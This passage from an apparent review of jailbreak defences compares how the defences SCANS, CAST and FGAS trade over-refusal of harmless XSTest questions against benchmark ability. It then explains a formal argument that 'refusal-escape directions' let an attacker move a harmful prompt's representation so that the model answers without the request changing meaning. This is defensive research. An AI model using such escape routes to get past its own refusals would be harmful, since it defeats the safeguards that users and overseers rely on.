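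| Model | Defence | XSTest answered | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 95.2% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| | SCANS | 42.0% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| | FGAS | 94.0% | 73.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 97.2% | 59.1% | 84.7% |
| | CAST | 95.6% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| | FGAS | 96.4% | 58.2% | 84.3% |

With SCANS, Qwen3-8B refused more than half of the harmless XSTest questions, while its MMLU and maths scores did not change. With CAST, Gemma-3-4B did nearly as well as before on XSTest but lost most of its ability to solve school maths problems. FGAS avoided both failures on these models. Its worst XSTest result was on Phi4-mini, where the share of questions answered fell from 90% to 86%.

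An unchanged MMLU score is especially weak evidence that a defence with a detector leaves benign prompts alone. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector, like NeuroArmor's, never fired on MMLU, so Falcon-Mamba's accuracy could not change.

MT-Bench also averages grades for answer quality, so its score can't distinguish a few refusals from slightly worse answers overall. If a model's answers average 5.21 out of 10 and a refusal scores 1, refusing about 3% of the questions would lower the average to 5.09, which is the drop that SafeInt caused on Vicuna. Slightly worse answers to every question could produce the same drop. If the benchmark has no role-plays, the score also can't show whether the defence affects them.

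A more informative test would present harmful and harmless requests both plainly and inside the same jailbreak wrappers, then report the refusal rate for each of the four combinations. It should include wrappers that the developers left out of training. Wu and Wei's harmful requests and their harmless counterparts would suit this test.

### A formal argument that exact safety has a cost

Better training data can reduce over-refusal, but there may be a limit to how far a single model can separate the two kinds of prompt. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a mathematical argument for such a limit. (This is not the group that developed SAID.)

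They treat a jailbreak as a gradual change to the vectors that represent a harmful prompt at the model's input. At any point there is a gradient g, the direction of change that most increases the model's tendency to answer. Part of g may alter the model's interpretation of the request as harmful. Subtracting that part leaves a refusal-escape direction:

escape direction = g − (part of g that changes the harmful meaning)

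Suppose g = (3, 4), and only the first number affects the harmful meaning. The escape direction is (0, 4), and an attacker can move along it to get an answer without changing what the request means. If refusal depended only on the harmful meaning, g would be (3, 0) and there would be no escape direction.

Chen and colleagues then ask what removing these directions entirely would require. Some of them come from parts of the network that training can't freely adjust, such as normalisation, so the attention and feed-forward modules have to cancel them. Let E be the combined effect of those modules. Removing the escape directions requires E = E_harmful throughout a region of harmful inputs, while normal behaviour requires E = E_benign throughout a region of benign ones. They prove that no single setting of the weights can satisfy both if E_harmful and E_benign are different functions.

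The argument rests on several assumptions:

- For small changes near a harmful prompt, only certain directions affect the model's interpretation of the request as harmful, and that interpretation matches the attacker's goal.
- One connected region contains both the harmful and the benign inputs, and the relevant functions are real-analytic on it, which means that a power series describes them around every point.
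- The attention and feed-forward modules have to do the cancelling.
- The two required functions really do differ.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If two real-analytic functions on a connected domain agree on any small open region of it, they agree on the whole domain, just as two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. E's values on the harmful inputs therefore determine its values on the benign ones.

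This rules out an exact solution, but it doesn't rule out a very close approximation. No real-analytic function can be exactly 0 for every x between 0 and 1 and exactly 1 for every x between 2 and 3. But the function 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 1.5))) is analytic and stays within a billionth of a billionth of those values on both intervals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice. They consider it likely that the two required functions differ in every real model, but they don't prove it.

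The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a defence that switches on at a threshold, because such a switch is not an analytic function. JBShield and FGAS can edit one prompt and leave another exactly as it was. Their difficulty is deciding which prompts to edit, and the theorem doesn't limit how accurate that decision can be.

Chen and colleagues support the analysis with experiments on five models and five attacks, with 100 pairs of plain and wrapped harmful prompts for each combination. They report that adding empty token positions to a harmful prompt exposed escape directions, and that these directions accounted for most of the shift from refusing to answering. Both results depend heavily on the setup. They defined the harmful meaning as the gradient at the original prompt, which made the escape direction there zero. Any sensitivity at the added positions therefore counted as escape.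 They also represented the meaning as one direction out of a very large number, so nearly every possible change counts as preserving it.

Chen and colleagues do not measure how the method affects benign prompts. They leave for future work a comparison with harmless changes to prompts and a test of whether suppressing the escape directions makes jailbreaks less successful.
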